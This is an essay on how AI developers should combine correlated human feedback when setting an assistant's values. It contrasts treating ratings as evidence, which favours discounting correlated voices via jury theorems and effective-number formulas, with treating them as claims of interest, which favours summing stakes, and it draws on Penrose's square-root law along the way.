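# Correlated Voices in Setting an AI System's Values: Evidence of What Is Right or Claims of Interest

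## Two ways to read what people tell the makers of an AI system

Companies that build AI assistants have to decide how the assistants should behave when people disagree about what is proper, such as how frankly to discuss an illness, when to refuse a request, or whether to step in when a user seems to be in danger. Some companies first ask other people, including paid raters, users and members of the public, and then have to turn many answers into one rule. How they should do that depends on whether they take an answer as evidence of which rule is right or as a claim by someone the rule will affect. The difference matters most when many of the answers come from people who think alike.

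### What the input consists of

The main technical route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts a score for any response, and then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Some versions ask for ratings or full rankings instead. In constitutional AI, people supply written principles, and another model uses them to judge the assistant's responses. The developer can write the principles itself or let the public vote on them, as in the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI.

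Consultations reach the assistant less directly, through a company's written policy. *AI Risk Prioritization* reports one that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran in June 2023. OpenAI had committed in advance to respond to the outcome. In it, 1,000 demographically representative Americans wrote and ranked endings for an unfinished sentence about AI safety whose last words were "I want to make sure". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company later asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it intends them to behave. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it made changes where they did not. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies of about the same size, in which people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

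Answers that come in by any of these routes tend to be correlated. People who answer in private and never speak to one another can still give correlated answers, because the same things have shaped them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the usual common causes: shared evidence, a shared language or method, and shared circumstances such as a noisy room. The resulting correlation is usually positive. If a misleading news report led one reader to a wrong conclusion, it probably led others there too. Members of a church or a profession share many such causes, as do raters who work for one platform from one set of instructions. People may also answer alike because a rule helps or harms them in the same way. Here, *correlated voices* means people whose answers are correlated, whatever the cause.

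### Evidence and interest

Suppose a developer proposes that its assistant should, by default, alert the family of an adult user who seems at risk, and two people reply that it should. One is a retired nurse with no close relatives, so the rule will never affect her. She has seen families learn too late, and she believes that alerts would on balance prevent deaths. If the developer showed her good data that people in danger stop confiding in an assistant that alerts families, she would change her mind. The other is a man whose sister is often ill, and he wants to be alerted if she seems at risk. The same data might not change his answer, because he is telling the developer what the rule would do for him.

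The *evidence reading* treats what people say as a sign of which answer is right, and it suits the nurse. The *interest reading* treats what people say as a claim on behalf of their own stake, meaning how much they gain or lose by the decision, and it suits the man. If fifty of the nurse's former colleagues give the same reply based on the same cases, the developer learns little beyond what she told it. The effective number of informants, meaning how many independent informants would provide as much information as the group, stays far below fifty-one. If fifty other people each have a sister like the man's, the decision affects whether fifty more families get a call, and the developer has to add their stakes to his.

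*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three similar roles that raters' judgements can play. Raters may extend the designers' judgement by applying it to more cases than the designers could review themselves. They may provide independent evidence about moral, social or other facts. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the broader population, to determine the system's outputs. Coyne's evidence model is the same as the evidence reading. The authority model only partly overlaps with the interest reading, because representatives can have the right to decide matters that don't affect them, and people who are greatly affected may have had no say. Coyne argues that the models call for different ways of soliciting, validating and combining judgements, and describes failures that come from conflating the models.

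The two are easy to conflate because developers seldom make clear in their questions which kind of answer they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same trouble in presidential elections, where voters may be deciding who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. A participant could complete CIP's "I want to make sure" with a considered view about the dangers of AI or with a worry about her own job. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists both user preferences and needs and public feedback as things the company learns from when it revises the document. Conitzer and colleagues define the stakeholders of an AI system as the people it will affect, which points to interests. But their reasons for consulting a broad group include both greater fairness and more accurate feedback on questions of truthfulness, and the second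 reason applies only if the feedback is evidence of something.

Ordinary RLHF runs the two together in its mathematics. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out, the method assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a common truth. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each response a score *r* and assumes that

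probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that a lead of one point means that raters prefer A about 73% of the time. Each choice is then a noisy measurement of the scores, which is the evidence reading. But where raters hold conflicting views, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote. Halpern and colleagues set out the result for an idealised case, with the population's preferences fully known and a reward model free to give any response any score. The fitted scores then rank responses exactly as the Borda count does, an old voting rule that here orders responses by the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers them to a randomly drawn rival.

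Every rater drawn in this way has the same weight, so the tally is a *headcount*. Equal weights are natural for claims by people with equal stakes, but they need further justification when the ratings are treated as evidence. In a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the most accurate rule only under certain conditions, such as when voters are equally competent, err independently and start with no reason to favour either option.

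### A default that divides 1,000 people

An invented example shows that the two readings can lead to very different conclusions. The developer asks 1,000 people, about as many as took part in the consultations by CIP and OpenAI, to rate the family-alert default from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour). Nine hundred of them belong to one community and share leaders and news sources, and their ratings average +0.6. The other 100 belong to a different community, and their ratings average −0.7.

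Either average could be a judgement or a claim. The 900 may believe that families in general are the best help in a crisis because they have heard so from people they trust. Or they may live among close relatives and want them alerted in a crisis of their own. Some of the 100 may think that every adult is entitled to confidentiality and that an alert breaches it, while others may have good reason to keep some relatives at a distance.

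If the developer treats the ratings as evidence, it will reject the default, provided that people within each community rely heavily enough on the same sources. The 900 then tell it little more than the 100 do, and the 100's ratings are further from zero. If it treats the ratings as claims by people with similar stakes, it will accept the default, because the larger community's claims far outweigh the smaller one's. The ratings alone don't determine which way the developer should treat them.

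### The general will and the will of all

Political theory has an older form of this problem. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the general will, which "looks only to the common interest", from the will of all, which considers private interest and "is only a sum of private wills" (translation as given in the New World Encyclopedia's *General will*). A citizen voting on a law may be giving her opinion of what is good for everyone or expressing her own interest, and her ballot looks the same either way.

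In *Rousseau's General Will*, Grofman and Feld (1988) interpret the general will through three ideas they attribute to Rousseau: that there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that when citizens try to identify it and vote accordingly, the assembly's vote is the most reliable way to find it. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 mathematical model of voting shares these assumptions. Condorcet showed that if voters choose independently between two answers, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows.

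Two years before Grofman and Feld, the philosopher Joshua Cohen had named this way of thinking an epistemic interpretation of voting, and Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn defended a similar view in the same year. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, quotes Cohen's definition. It requires that there be a standard of correct decisions independent of current consensus and of the outcome of votes, and that votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard rather than personal preferences for policies. On the opposing view, a vote expresses a personal preference, and the goal is an outcome that pleases as many people as possible within the bounds of fairness. David Estlund calls this the received view of democracy in Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*.

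The epistemic view is the evidence reading applied to elections. The preference view is close to the interest reading but wider, because people have preferences about matters in which they have no stake, including how strangers should live. Evidence and interest also overlap. Estlund observes that the common interest must surely be some function of individual interests. If he is right, a judgement about the best default is largely a judgement about how the default would affect people. The nurse is making that kind of judgement, and she is considering everybody's interests, while the man with the sister is pressing his own.

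Rousseau also wrote that once factions form, "there are no longer as many voters as there are men". Grofman and Feld took him to be objecting that bloc voting reduces the number of independent judgements. Estlund thought it at least as important that members of a faction answer a different question from the one they are asked. When asked whether a measure is in the common interest of the whole society, he argued, they say whether it is in the common interest of the faction, so their votes contain no shared wisdom to pool. Grofman and Feld strongly agreed in their reply that factions can shift attention in this way.

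The same disagreement applies to the 900. On the bloc account, they count as only a few informants, so a developer looking for evidence should give each of them a small weight. But if they were answering a question about their own community, a small weight is also a mistake. Their ratings are then good evidence of what 900 people want for themselves but poor evidence about the right default for everyone, whatever weight the developer gives them.

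Rousseau himself may not have held the epistemic view. Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Factions in Rousseau's du contrat social and federal representation*, find the Condorcet reading tempting but inconsistent with crucial passages. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* contains the more basic objection that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will, so it cannot also be evidence of it. Likewise, if a developer defines the right default as whatever most people endorse, the evidence reading does not apply, because there is nothing for the ratings to be evidence of. The evidence reading needs a standard that exists before the vote, though not necessarily a moral truth independent of all human opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be a standard that a society constructed for itself beforehand.

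### Discounting schemes

A *discounting scheme* is a rule that gives each voice less weight when it is correlated or socially connected with others. In the family-alert ratings, such a rule would typically give a member of the large community less weight than a member of the small one. Federal assemblies in which each country casts a single block vote have long done something similar, typically giving large countries more weight than small ones but less than in proportion to their populations. Bovens and Beisbart argue that Rousseau's misgivings about factions, properly understood, are central to justifying such weights.

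In work on AI, the idea appears as an exception to anonymity, the standard requirement that the result of a vote should stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Anonymity rules out all weighted voting. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might depart from it because some raters have more experience than others, and because some "are influenced by others", so their ratings are not completely independent inputs. Only the second reason would support a discounting scheme, since extra weight for experience doesn't depend on who is connected to whom. Influence affects how much a developer learns from a rating, but it doesn't show how much the rater stands to gain or lose. Conitzer and colleagues don't propose a discounting scheme, and they leave open whether democratic norms for voting should also apply to AI.

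## The evidence reading: agreement from a shared source adds little

A developer who treats the family-alert ratings as evidence is much like a doctor reading test results. If the doctor runs one blood sample through the same machine ten times, she learns little more than she would from one reading, because a contaminated sample spoils all ten. Ratings from people who took their views from one source are like those repeated readings. The reason to give them less weight is easiest to see by starting with a crowd whose members share no mistakes, then working out how much shared mistakes weaken the evidence.

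### Condorcet's jury theorem

In its exact form, Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one of two answers, and that *p* is greater than 1/2. It also assumes that votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

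If *p* is 0.6, each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of three voters is right when all three are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is about 65%, and with 101 voters it rises to about 98%. If the group is large enough, its majority is very likely to be right even when each voter is only slightly better than chance. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. Their majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

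Dietrich and Spiekermann take that number as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, because real electorates are not infallible. The family-alert question also gives an absurd result. Suppose all 900 members of the large community favour the default, all 100 members of the small one oppose it, and each person independently has a 51% chance of being right. A developer who began with even odds should then put the odds on the default at (0.51/0.49)^800, or about 80 trillion to one. That is far too much confidence to draw from 1,000 weak opinions, 900 of which come from people with the same leaders and news sources.

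### What shared causes do to the theorem

The assumption of independence fails when opinions have common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, without letting them communicate. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will give the same wrong answer. They may also share a mistaken theory about how certain prices move together, or the weather may give them all headaches. Asking more economists helps little, because the new ones read the same figures.

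The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence, because the facts that one has to hold fixed to make independence plausible are the same facts that make competence implausible. For the economists, the common cause to hold fixed is the figures they had. Given those figures, their remaining mistakes may well be independent. But if the figures were misleading, each economist was more likely to be wrong than right.

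Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore weaken the assumption of competence. They allow for misleading circumstances, but assume that helpful ones are at least as likely. More exactly, a person's chance of being right is at least as likely to be above 1/2 by any given margin as below 1/2 by the same margin. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but they do not become infallible. As a group grows, its probability of being right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

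Suppose the large community's news has an 80% chance of being sound. Each member has a 70% chance of judging a rule correctly if the news is sound, and a 30% chance if it is misleading. One member is then right 62% of the time, a majority of three 67% of the time, and a majority of either 101 or 901 about 80% of the time. A large majority almost always follows the news, so adding members cannot raise its accuracy above the 80% chance that the news is sound. In a different model, Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can even make the jury less accurate, up to a certain size, before further growth begins to help.

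The theorem can tolerate some correlation. According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017), Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that large majorities still become reliable if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Covariance measures how far two people's errors tend to go in the same direction. Pivato extends the result to many other ways of combining opinions, including averaging numerical estimates, which is closer to what a developer does with ratings. He mainly requires that the average covariance between different people's errors shrink to zero as the group grows. He also requires that each person's answer point to the correct option on average, and that the average variance of the errors grow more slowly than the group.

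The formula for the variance of an average explains the condition. If *n* people's errors have average variance *v* and average covariance *c*, then

variance of the group's average = *v*/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*c*.

The first term is the error that people do not share, and it approaches zero as *n* grows. The second term approaches *c*, so unless *c* goes to zero, the average keeps a fixed amount of error however many people join.

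Whether *c* goes to zero depends on how people are connected. Pivato proves that it does if each person's errors correlate only with those of their direct contacts and the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. Deliberation is also harmless, as long as no participant is too influential. Conversation between neighbours is therefore less of a problem than a common broadcast. If everyone in a community follows the same broadcaster, each new member shares as much error with the others as they already share with each other, so *c* does not fall as the community grows.

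### The effective number of informants

The same formula gives a simple measure of what a correlated group is worth. Suppose that each of *n* people makes an error with variance *v*, and that the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. Correlation is covariance divided by the variance when the variances are equal, so the average covariance is *rv*, and the variance of the group's average becomes

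*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent people would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The group is worth *n* informants if *r* is 0 and one informant if *r* is 1. For any *r* in between, the effective number rises with *n* but never passes 1/*r*, because for large *n* both the top and bottom of the fraction grow in proportion to *n*.

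| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 900 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 900 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 90.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even quite modest influence can produce a correlation of 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a classical model in which each person copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that people otherwise judge independently and as well as the leader. Two followers then share an error through the leader only when both have copied, so if each copies with probability *q*, their errors have correlation *q*². A correlation of 0.1 requires a *q* of just under a third. A million people who think for themselves about two times in three can therefore be worth no more than ten independent informants.

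### The family-alert ratings as evidence

To apply this to the 1,000 ratings, the developer must assume that everyone is estimating the same thing, which is how good or bad the family-alert default really is on the scale from −1 to +1. Suppose each rating has an error variance of 1, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each community and 0 between the two. To minimize the variance of the combined estimate, the developer should weight each community's average in proportion to that community's effective number.

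| | Large community | Small community |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 900 | 100 |
| Effective number | 9.90 | 9.17 |
| Weight of the average | 0.519 | 0.481 |
| Average rating | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Weight × average | +0.311 | −0.337 |

The sum is about −0.03, so the developer rejects the default. A headcount would have given +0.47. Each member of the large community has a weight of 0.519/900, about an eighth of the 0.481/100 for each member of the small community. The extra 800 people in the large community add about 0.7 of an informant.

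This discount implies nothing about the ability or honesty of the 900. It applies equally to the first and last members of the community to reply, and it would apply to the small community if that grew. A member of the 900 who cares only whether the default is right should want the developer to use these weights, because they produce the more accurate estimate. For the same reason, a patient should want her doctor to ignore a second copy of a test result, even when the result is the one she hoped for.

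The weights also protect the developer from false confidence. If the developer treated all 1,000 ratings as independent, the headcount average of +0.47 would have a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 0.03, and the default would look certain to be good. Including the shared error raises the standard error to about 0.29. The better-weighted estimate of −0.03 has a standard error of about 0.23, so it is only a weak reason to reject the default. A developer that took the evidence reading seriously would probably look for more informants from other communities before deciding.

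The result depends on the correlations, which the developer has to estimate. If the correlation within each community is below about 0.05, the weighted average is positive and the default passes. Above that, the average is negative, though never below −0.05, the plain average of the two communities' ratings. The discount also requires people to share more error with their own community than with outsiders. If errors were correlated as strongly across the communities as within them, the best weights would be equal for everyone, as in a headcount. An error common to all 1,000 people shifts both averages together, so it gives no reason to trust one community's average more than the other's.

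A correlation of 0.1 may also be too low here. If it were right, the gap between the two averages would typically be about 0.5, but the actual gap is 1.3. The calculation already assumes an error variance of 1, the largest the scale allows, so more variable raters cannot explain the gap. Either people within each community share much more error than the calculation assumes, or the two communities are estimating different things, in which case the calculation does not apply. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 1.3 would not be unusual, and the weighted average would still be about −0.05.

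### Agreement between people who are right

The *r* in these formulas is the correlation of errors, which is easily confused with the correlation of answers. Pivato points out that two perfectly reliable voters will always vote alike, but the covariance of their errors is zero because neither makes any. Competent people agree because they are responding to the same facts, so a rule that penalised all agreement would penalise competence.

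Even moderately reliable people agree a good deal. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* considers two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer a logic question correctly five times in six. If their errors are independent, both are right 25 times in 36 and both are wrong once in 36, so on yes-or-no questions they agree 72% of the time. Over many questions, half with the answer yes, their answers would have a correlation of 0.44. A developer who put 0.44 into the formula would count 100 such students as about two informants, when the correct count is 100.

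Barnett avoids the mistake by defining independence with the truth held fixed. Once it is known whether the claim is true or false, learning what Beth thinks should not change the probability that Chad holds the same view. If Beth's view still helps predict Chad's agreement, something other than the facts is producing that agreement. A teacher can check this for logic questions by using the answer key. The family-alert default has no answer key, so the developer cannot get *r* from the ratings alone and has to find out why people agree. They may share circumstances rather than a mistake.

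Errors can also go in opposite directions, and agreement is then worth more than it would be between independent people. In one of Barnett's cases, Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake, so when they agree they must be right. Their errors have a correlation of −0.2, and by the formula they count as 2.5 informants. Barnett thinks milder versions are realistic, for example when two people have complementary skills. Pivato makes a similar point about opposed political factions, whose errors may partly cancel, although he adds that the correlation within each faction may do more harm than the opposition does good. This gives a developer a reason to seek out groups that are likely to go wrong in different ways. Adding a few more such groups would improve its estimate more than thousands more ratings from the 900.

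### Whether numbers count among dependent believers

Philosophers have discussed the same problem, mostly without statistics. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether it is reasonable for a layperson to side with the majority when experts disagree. He argues that an additional expert's agreement doesn't always strengthen a position, even if every opinion deserves some trust to begin with. His examples are a guru whose followers adopt all his opinions, and a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically, which should be no more credible than if it were heard from one.

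Once a listener knows what the guru thinks, a follower's agreement can change the odds only if the follower was more likely to agree when the guru was right than when the guru was wrong. If the follower would have agreed in either case, his agreement gives the listener no further evidence, even though he is right exactly as often as the guru. Goldman considers the reply that each new expert, unlike a rumour-spreader, has some record of reliability, but such a record does not ensure that the expert's agreement adds evidence.

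Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." He discusses the old argument that God must exist because nearly everyone believes it. A handful of people who reach a belief independently, he writes, could provide better evidence for it than many millions who reach it by influencing one another or through common sources. He adds that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in past decades.

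Kelly also discusses an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. Kelly concludes that Cohen should sharply discount the numbers on both sides, because a student's belief is not further evidence once one knows the teacher's. This is true even if the student becomes more reliable by deferring, as may happen when the teacher is the better judge. Kelly warns that people who overlook this will rely too much on what others think and too little on the arguments themselves. A developer can likewise examine the reasons that the 900 give for the default, and the strength of those reasons doesn't depend on how many people offer them.

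According to Lo Guercio, both those who think we should move towards the opinions of equally able people who disagree with us and those who think we may keep our own accept that a second dissenter who depends on the first adds nothing. Jennifer Lackey challenged this consensus in 2013. As Barnett reports her argument, there is no good way to define the kind of dependence that would make an opinion worthless. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in an exam. If he first checked it, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied blindly, he would have copied nonsense just as readily, so he was not her equal as a reasoner. We can then ignore him for being irrational, without needing a special principle about dependence.

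Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people know a method for telling a chicken's sex by its strut, and one woman, Dawn, knows another that uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn judges a chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the disagreement is between two equally accurate methods. Even though the millions may have discovered their method separately, their opinions count as one because, after hearing any one of them, the onlooker could have predicted the rest with certainty.

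He defines one opinion as completely dependent on another if knowing the second would make it rational to be certain of the first before learning it. This definition handles most of Lackey's examples. When Chad checks the answer and might have changed it, his agreement was not certain in advance, so it adds something. Suppose he catches half of Beth's mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. If Beth's answer alone would justify 83% confidence, Chad's agreement after checking raises that to 91%. If he had worked independently and were as reliable as Beth, his agreement would raise it to 96%. Lackey also denies that support declines as dependence increases. The complementary skills case shows that she is right about some forms of dependence, but it gives no reason to add weight to agreement from a common source.

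*When experts disagree* (2006) replies to Goldman that his principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, that his formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption, and that his examples are unconvincing. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* criticizes both sides of a related debate, over whether majorities among philosophers matter, for not estimating how much harm dependence does. For the developer, that is the important question. Few of the 900 are likely to have either simply repeated their leaders' view or worked out their own from nothing, so the answer depends on how readily they would have rejected the default if their leaders had supported it for bad reasons.

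Differences within the community do not settle whether its members formed their views independently. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but his answer adds no information for someone who has seen Beth's. If one member of the 900 rates the default at +0.4 and another at +0.9, they may have thought about it separately, or they may be repeating the same view with different amounts of noise. Averaging many noisy copies gives the developer a better estimate of the original opinion but no more evidence that the opinion is right.

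### What the evidence reading needs from ethics

All these calculations involve error, which is distance from an answer that is right independently of the tally. Without such an answer, *r* has no meaning. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that this requirement excludes views on which an answer is right simply because the proper procedure produced it.

Part of the family-alert question easily meets this requirement. Whether alerts prevent deaths, and whether people stop confiding in an assistant that sends them, are matters of fact. People can share a mistaken belief about these facts, and even someone who denies that there are moral truths can discount correlated opinions about them. But these facts don't determine how much it matters when someone stops confiding, compared with a prevented death. For that part of the question, the evidence reading also needs a standard for values.

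Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, supplies one. On this view, the 900 may be wrong about confidentiality just as the economists were wrong about the banks. Weaker views also work. Constructivism, for example, holds that a society makes its moral standards instead of discovering them, and this is enough if the society made them before the vote. One might also say that the right default is whatever people would endorse if they knew the facts and had thought carefully, which makes their present ratings fallible evidence of it. Or the developer might adopt an aim, such as preventing serious harm without losing users' trust, and ask people which default would serve it best.

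Judgements of taste are harder to fit into the evidence reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may express desires, and a desire is not evidence of a correct answer. The calculation also fails under a form of relativism on which each community has its own right answer, even though that view allows for moral truth. The 900 and the 100 would then be estimating different quantities, so a weighted average of the two would not estimate either quantity.

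Besides having a standard, people have to be better than chance at meeting it. If *p* in Condorcet's theorem is below 1/2, larger groups are more likely to be wrong. Barnett concedes that it may be difficult or even impossible to settle how reliable someone is on topics such as politics, philosophy or religion. This is the least secure part of the evidence reading, because a developer can check forecasts about deaths against what happens but has no similar check for judgements about what confidentiality is worth. However, this is an objection to trusting the ratings at all, and it does not support counting the 900 in full.

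Whether agreement counts as shared error can depend on what standard makes a default right or wrong. Suppose the 900 favour alerts because their elders taught them that families look after their own. For a realist, the elders are a common source that may be mistaken, so the developer should discount those who repeat what they taught. For a constructivist who thinks a society's settled customs determine what is right in it, the elders may have taught the 900 the standard itself. If so, the 900 agree because they know that standard and are right, and the developer should not discount their agreement.

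## The interest reading: each affected person counts, however alike

Testing one blood sample ten times tells a doctor little more than testing it once, but ten patients with the same infection need ten courses of medicine. None of them is less ill because the others have the same illness. Similarly, a developer who takes the family-alert ratings as claims of interest counts each of the 900 members of the large community, even if the default affects them all in the same way.

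### The sum of stakes

Suppose that each rating accurately measures a person's stake, from +1 for a large gain to −1 for a large loss. The simplest way to count everyone is to add the stakes:

900 × 0.6 − 100 × 0.7 = 540 − 70 = +470.

The total is positive, so the developer accepts the default. Correlation doesn't affect the total, which depends only on the numbers added. Three people who each gain 0.6 gain 1.8 in total, and so do three people who gain 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

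The origin of a stake doesn't change its size either. The 900 may want alerts because they all grew up in households where relatives look after one another in a crisis. That common cause would be a reason to treat them as a few informants on the evidence reading, but on the interest reading it only explains why a missed call would hurt so many of them. Kelly remarked that higher birth rates in Muslim countries would not have strengthened the intellectual case for Islam. But they would have meant more people with an interest in being free to practise it.

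The case against discounting is clearest from one person's position. Suppose a woman in the large community has a brother who is ill and often in danger, and nobody else there has a relative like him. The developer gives her claim full weight. Over the years, other people's brothers fall ill too. A discounting scheme would reduce the weight of her claim with each new case because others had come to need the same thing, although nothing about her or her brother had changed. With the formula from the evidence reading and a correlation of 0.1, all the families together could never have the weight of more than ten. On the evidence reading, a discount is justified because it improves accuracy, but that gives her no reason to accept one.

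Adding the scores requires that +0.6 stand for about the same benefit whoever gives it, which is hard to check. The scale's limit also matters, because nobody can report a loss greater than 1. However badly the default hurt the 100, they could subtract at most 100 from the total, and the 900's +540 would outweigh them.

### Asking fewer people and counting fewer people

The more alike the members' stakes are, the fewer people the developer needs to interview. If all 900 had exactly the same stake, it could interview one of them and multiply her answer by 900. If their stakes were similar but not identical, it would need a few more interviews. To estimate the community's average stake with a standard error of 0.1, the developer needs a random sample of 90 people if the stakes have a variance of 1, the most the scale allows, and 10 people if the variance is 0.1. In every case it multiplies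 the sample's average by 900, because the default affects 900 people whether or not the developer interviewed them.

A small sample is nearly as informative as a large one on both readings. On the evidence reading, this is only because interviewing all 900 members would not remove a mistake they share. On the interest reading, what the members have in common is part of what the developer wants to measure, and interviewing all 900 would give the exact total.

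A developer can easily confuse interviewing fewer people with counting fewer people's interests. Suppose it interviews ten people from each community, which is sensible if it wants to understand both, and then averages the 20 ratings. The result is about −0.05, so it rejects the default. That average is wrong as a measure of total interest because it gives both communities equal weight, when one has 900 people and the other 100. The developer should have multiplied each community's average by its size. By omitting that step, it discounts each person in the larger community without having decided to.

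### Penrose's square-root law

A well-known rule gives large groups less weight than their share of the population. It applies to a *two-tier vote*, in which groups send delegates whose votes carry assigned weights, as in the Council of the European Union. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, when diplomats were designing a successor to the League of Nations. According to *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015), he thought weights proportional to population ignored the "elementary statistics of majority voting".

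Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same influence. A citizen decides the outcome only if her vote tips her own group and her delegate's vote then tips the assembly. Grimmett (2018), in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, lists the assumptions that people vote independently and that each is equally likely to vote either way. The chance that one vote tips a group of *n* people is then about √(2/(π*n*)), which is 8.0% in a group of 100 and 2.7% in a group of 900. The larger group has nine times as many members, but each member's chance is a third as large, so its delegate needs three times the other delegate's chance of tipping the assembly. In general, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the group's size.

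Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, arrive at the same ratio from the interest reading's aim of maximising the total benefit to everyone. They show that a delegate's best weight is the net benefit expected when that delegate votes yes. If 62% of a country favours a proposal and 38% opposes it, the delegate's yes represents a net 24% of the population. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, explain that the delegate acts against the will of the minority at home and so represents only the margin.

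Suppose that each person gains or loses 1 from a proposal, with equal probability and independently of everyone else. Gains and losses within a group of *n* people then largely cancel, leaving a net gain or loss that averages about √(2*n*/π) in size, which is 24 for a group of 900 and 8 for a group of 100. A typical division among the 900 is 462 to 438. The larger group's delegate should therefore have three times the weight of the smaller group's. If the members of each group have identical interests, nothing cancels, so the margins are 900 and 100 and the weights should be 9 to 1.

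Barberà and Jackson's smallest example shows why. Two countries have one inhabitant each and a third has three, all with independent interests. Weights proportional to population let the third country decide everything, and the expected total benefit is 1.5. The third country's best weight is 1.5, because its delegate often represents a majority of only two to one. That weight has the same effect as one vote per country and raises the expected total to 1.75. If the three inhabitants instead always have the same interest, the same calculation gives an expected total of 2.5 with one vote per country and 3 when the third country decides.

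Penrose's law reduces the weight of large groups because their members disagree. The reduction disappears when those members agree, so the law gives no reason to discount people for being alike. As Barberà and Jackson write, higher correlation will generally lead to higher weights.

### How much likeness it takes

Real groups lie between complete independence and complete agreement. Barberà and Jackson model them as collections of blocks, such as farmers or union members, with identical interests inside each block and independent interests across blocks. If the 900 consist of nine blocks of 100 and the small community is one such block, the best weights are about 2.5 to 1. If both communities have the same number of blocks, the best weights are 9 to 1. Whether square-root or proportional weights are best therefore depends on how interests are distributed. Barberà and Jackson found that blocks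 of a fixed size, one million people, accounted for 96% of the variation in the EU voting weights under the Treaty of Nice, while population alone accounted for 81%. The later draft Constitution proposed weights proportional to population, which would be best if every country had the same number of blocks. Barberà and Jackson regard the exercise as exploratory and expect the truth to lie somewhere between blocks of a fixed size and a fixed number of blocks.

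Other models suggest that a modest amount of common interest is enough to make weights nearly proportional. Beisbart and Hartmann (2010), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies*, split each person's benefit into a part shared with the rest of the state and a personal part. In a large population the personal parts average out and the shared part remains, even if it is much smaller. They conclude that the case of independent interests is unstable and the case of shared interests is the one to study. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) likewise says that Penrose's rule "lacks robustness".

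Kirsch and Langner find an exception when people influence one another directly and no common belief is involved. The square-root law then still holds as long as the influence is weak. At a critical strength the weights become proportional to *n*^(3/4), or about 5.2 to 1 for the two communities, and above it they become proportional to *n*. They also consider a strong common belief across all the groups. The delegates then nearly always vote alike, so the distribution of weights hardly matters.

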